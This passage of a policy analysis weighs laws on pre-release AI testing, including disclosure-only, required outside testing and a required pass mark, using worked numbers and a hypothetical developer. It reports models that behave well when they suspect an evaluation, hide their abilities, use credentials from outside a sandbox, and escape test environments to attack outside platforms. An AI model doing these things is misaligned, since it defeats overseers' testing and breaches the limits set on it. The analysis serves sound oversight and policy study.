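The review supports the case for outside testing. Anthropic showed METR examples withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under a disclosure law, outsiders would have had only the more flattering public version.

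It also shows how hard it would be to write a pass mark for misalignment. METR's answer was roughly that the risk is probably low but the evidence can't rule it out. If a law required proof of safety, the developer would fail, as would probably every other leading developer. The developer would pass if the law required only a reasonable belief that the risk was low, and it could then advertise that it had passed.

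Test findings can also go out of date quickly. METR published its findings about three months after the period they described, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 only 20 days later. A conclusion that rests on a model's limited abilities may not hold for a more capable one, so an annual audit or a review of the previous model is a poor substitute for testing each new model.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. Britain's AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In these evaluations, testers give a model a chance to misbehave and watch what it does. If the model suspects a test, good behaviour might mean that it is well behaved or only that it thinks someone is watching.

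A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make the results much less informative. Suppose testers run 200 cases and the model misbehaves in none. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 1.5% of similar cases. But if suspicion might affect its behaviour, and it suspected a test in 96% of the 200 cases, only the other eight show how it behaves without that suspicion. Eight good results are consistent with a misbehaviour rate as high as 31%, because (1 − 0.31)⁸ is about 0.05.

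That calculation assumes the 192 other cases tell us nothing. A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does, so those cases probably still carry some information. But a model might also suspect a test without showing it, in which case even the remaining eight are unreliable.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 are ambiguous for the same reason. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security (November 2026). The model may really have improved a great deal, but its outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

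This problem is less serious for tests of ability. A model that writes a working attack on a browser has shown that it can, whatever it believed about its situation. A failure to write one is less informative, since the tester may have used poor prompts or the model may have held back. A rule requiring tests before release can therefore catch many dangerous abilities, but a clean result should be given less weight than a bad one, especially in tests for misalignment.

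The rule may also apply too late. OpenAI's models, one of them still unreleased, attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. The governor's office says that models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents. Requiring more tests without requiring secure places to run them could make such incidents more common. These incidents support the November report's proposal to cover training and development as well as deployment.

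### Three laws and one careless developer

A hypothetical developer that doesn't care about its reputation has a new model ready on 1 June. Launching immediately would earn it an extra $2.5 million a day until a rival catches up. A proper two-week test would probably reveal that the model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The outcome depends on which of three laws applies.

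Suppose the law requires only disclosure. The developer's framework promises a one-day review of benchmark scores. The developer carries out the review, misses the weapons problem, and launches on 2 June with a report saying that no outside tester took part. All of this is lawful. The report might alarm a careful reader, but by then the model is on sale and the weapons problem is still undiscovered.

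**Under required outside testing without a pass mark**, the state assigns a tester, who needs the model for two weeks, so the earliest lawful launch is 15 June. The tester finds the problem and tells the company and the state, and the public gets a summary. The developer is still allowed to launch, but the documented warning could frighten customers and insurers and would make it hard to argue in court later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Many companies would stop and add safeguards, though this one might not.

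The developer might also refuse the test. The state would almost certainly find out at once, because its tester would never receive the model. But two weeks of extra sales are worth $35 million. If the penalties were the same as under SB 53 and a court found three violations, the developer would pay at most $3 million. To remove the gain, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 million for each day the untested model was on sale, or the state would need the power to order the model's withdrawal.

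**A required result.** The developer can't launch until the tester confirms that the model, with its safeguards, is below a danger threshold set by the state. If the developer obeys, only this one of the three laws is certain to stop the release once the tester has found the problem. But this law also makes the outcome depend much more on the quality of the test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a good test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A law requiring the test would block eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, so more than half of the blocked models would be safe. Of the 83 that pass, two would be dangerous, or 2.4%. If models learn to hide their abilities and the test catches only 40% of the dangerous ones, six of the 87 that pass would be dangerous, or 6.9%. The law would still block nine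 safe models but stop only half as many dangerous ones, and customers may trust the approved models more than they should.

| | Disclosure only | Required outside testing | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest lawful launch | 2 June | 15 June | 15 June if the model passes; otherwise after the developer fixes it |
| Who chooses the test | The developer | The tester, under state standards | The tester, under state standards |
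| Who learns of the danger before launch | Probably nobody | The developer, the state and the public | The developer and the state |
| Can the developer launch anyway? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main weakness | A weak test is lawful | A company can ignore the result | A wrong result blocks a safe model or approves a dangerous one |
| Closest American example | SB 53 | McNerney's proposal to mandate evaluations | The Senate draft |

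The examples in the last row are approximate. The stalled Senate draft that Stan described comes close to requiring a result, because it would let the federal government block unsafe models. The November report could fit either of the last two columns. Its baseline standards would be a pass mark if they defined an acceptable result, but if they covered only how to test, companies could still launch after a bad result.

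The report's shutdown power could strengthen the middle option. The state wouldn't have to approve each launch, but it could act if a company ignored a serious warning. As CalMatters describes it, though, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That may be too late for a model that helps with biological weapons, since one user could get the instructions on the first day. Legislators would need to specify whether a bad test result is enough to trigger a shutdown order.

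They would also need to limit officials' discretion, for example by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal, to avoid a repeat of the unexplained federal order against Anthropic in June 2026.

Requiring models to pass a test is easier to justify for dangers that testers can measure reliably. They can measure fairly directly whether a model writes working cyberattacks or gives accurate help with a pathogen, and then check whether its safeguards prevent this. They have no comparably reliable measure of misalignment, so requiring models to pass a misalignment test would either block almost all of them or approve models on weak evidence.

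Testing before release matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are released, a shutdown order cannot reach every copy, so the test may be the state's only chance to prevent harm.
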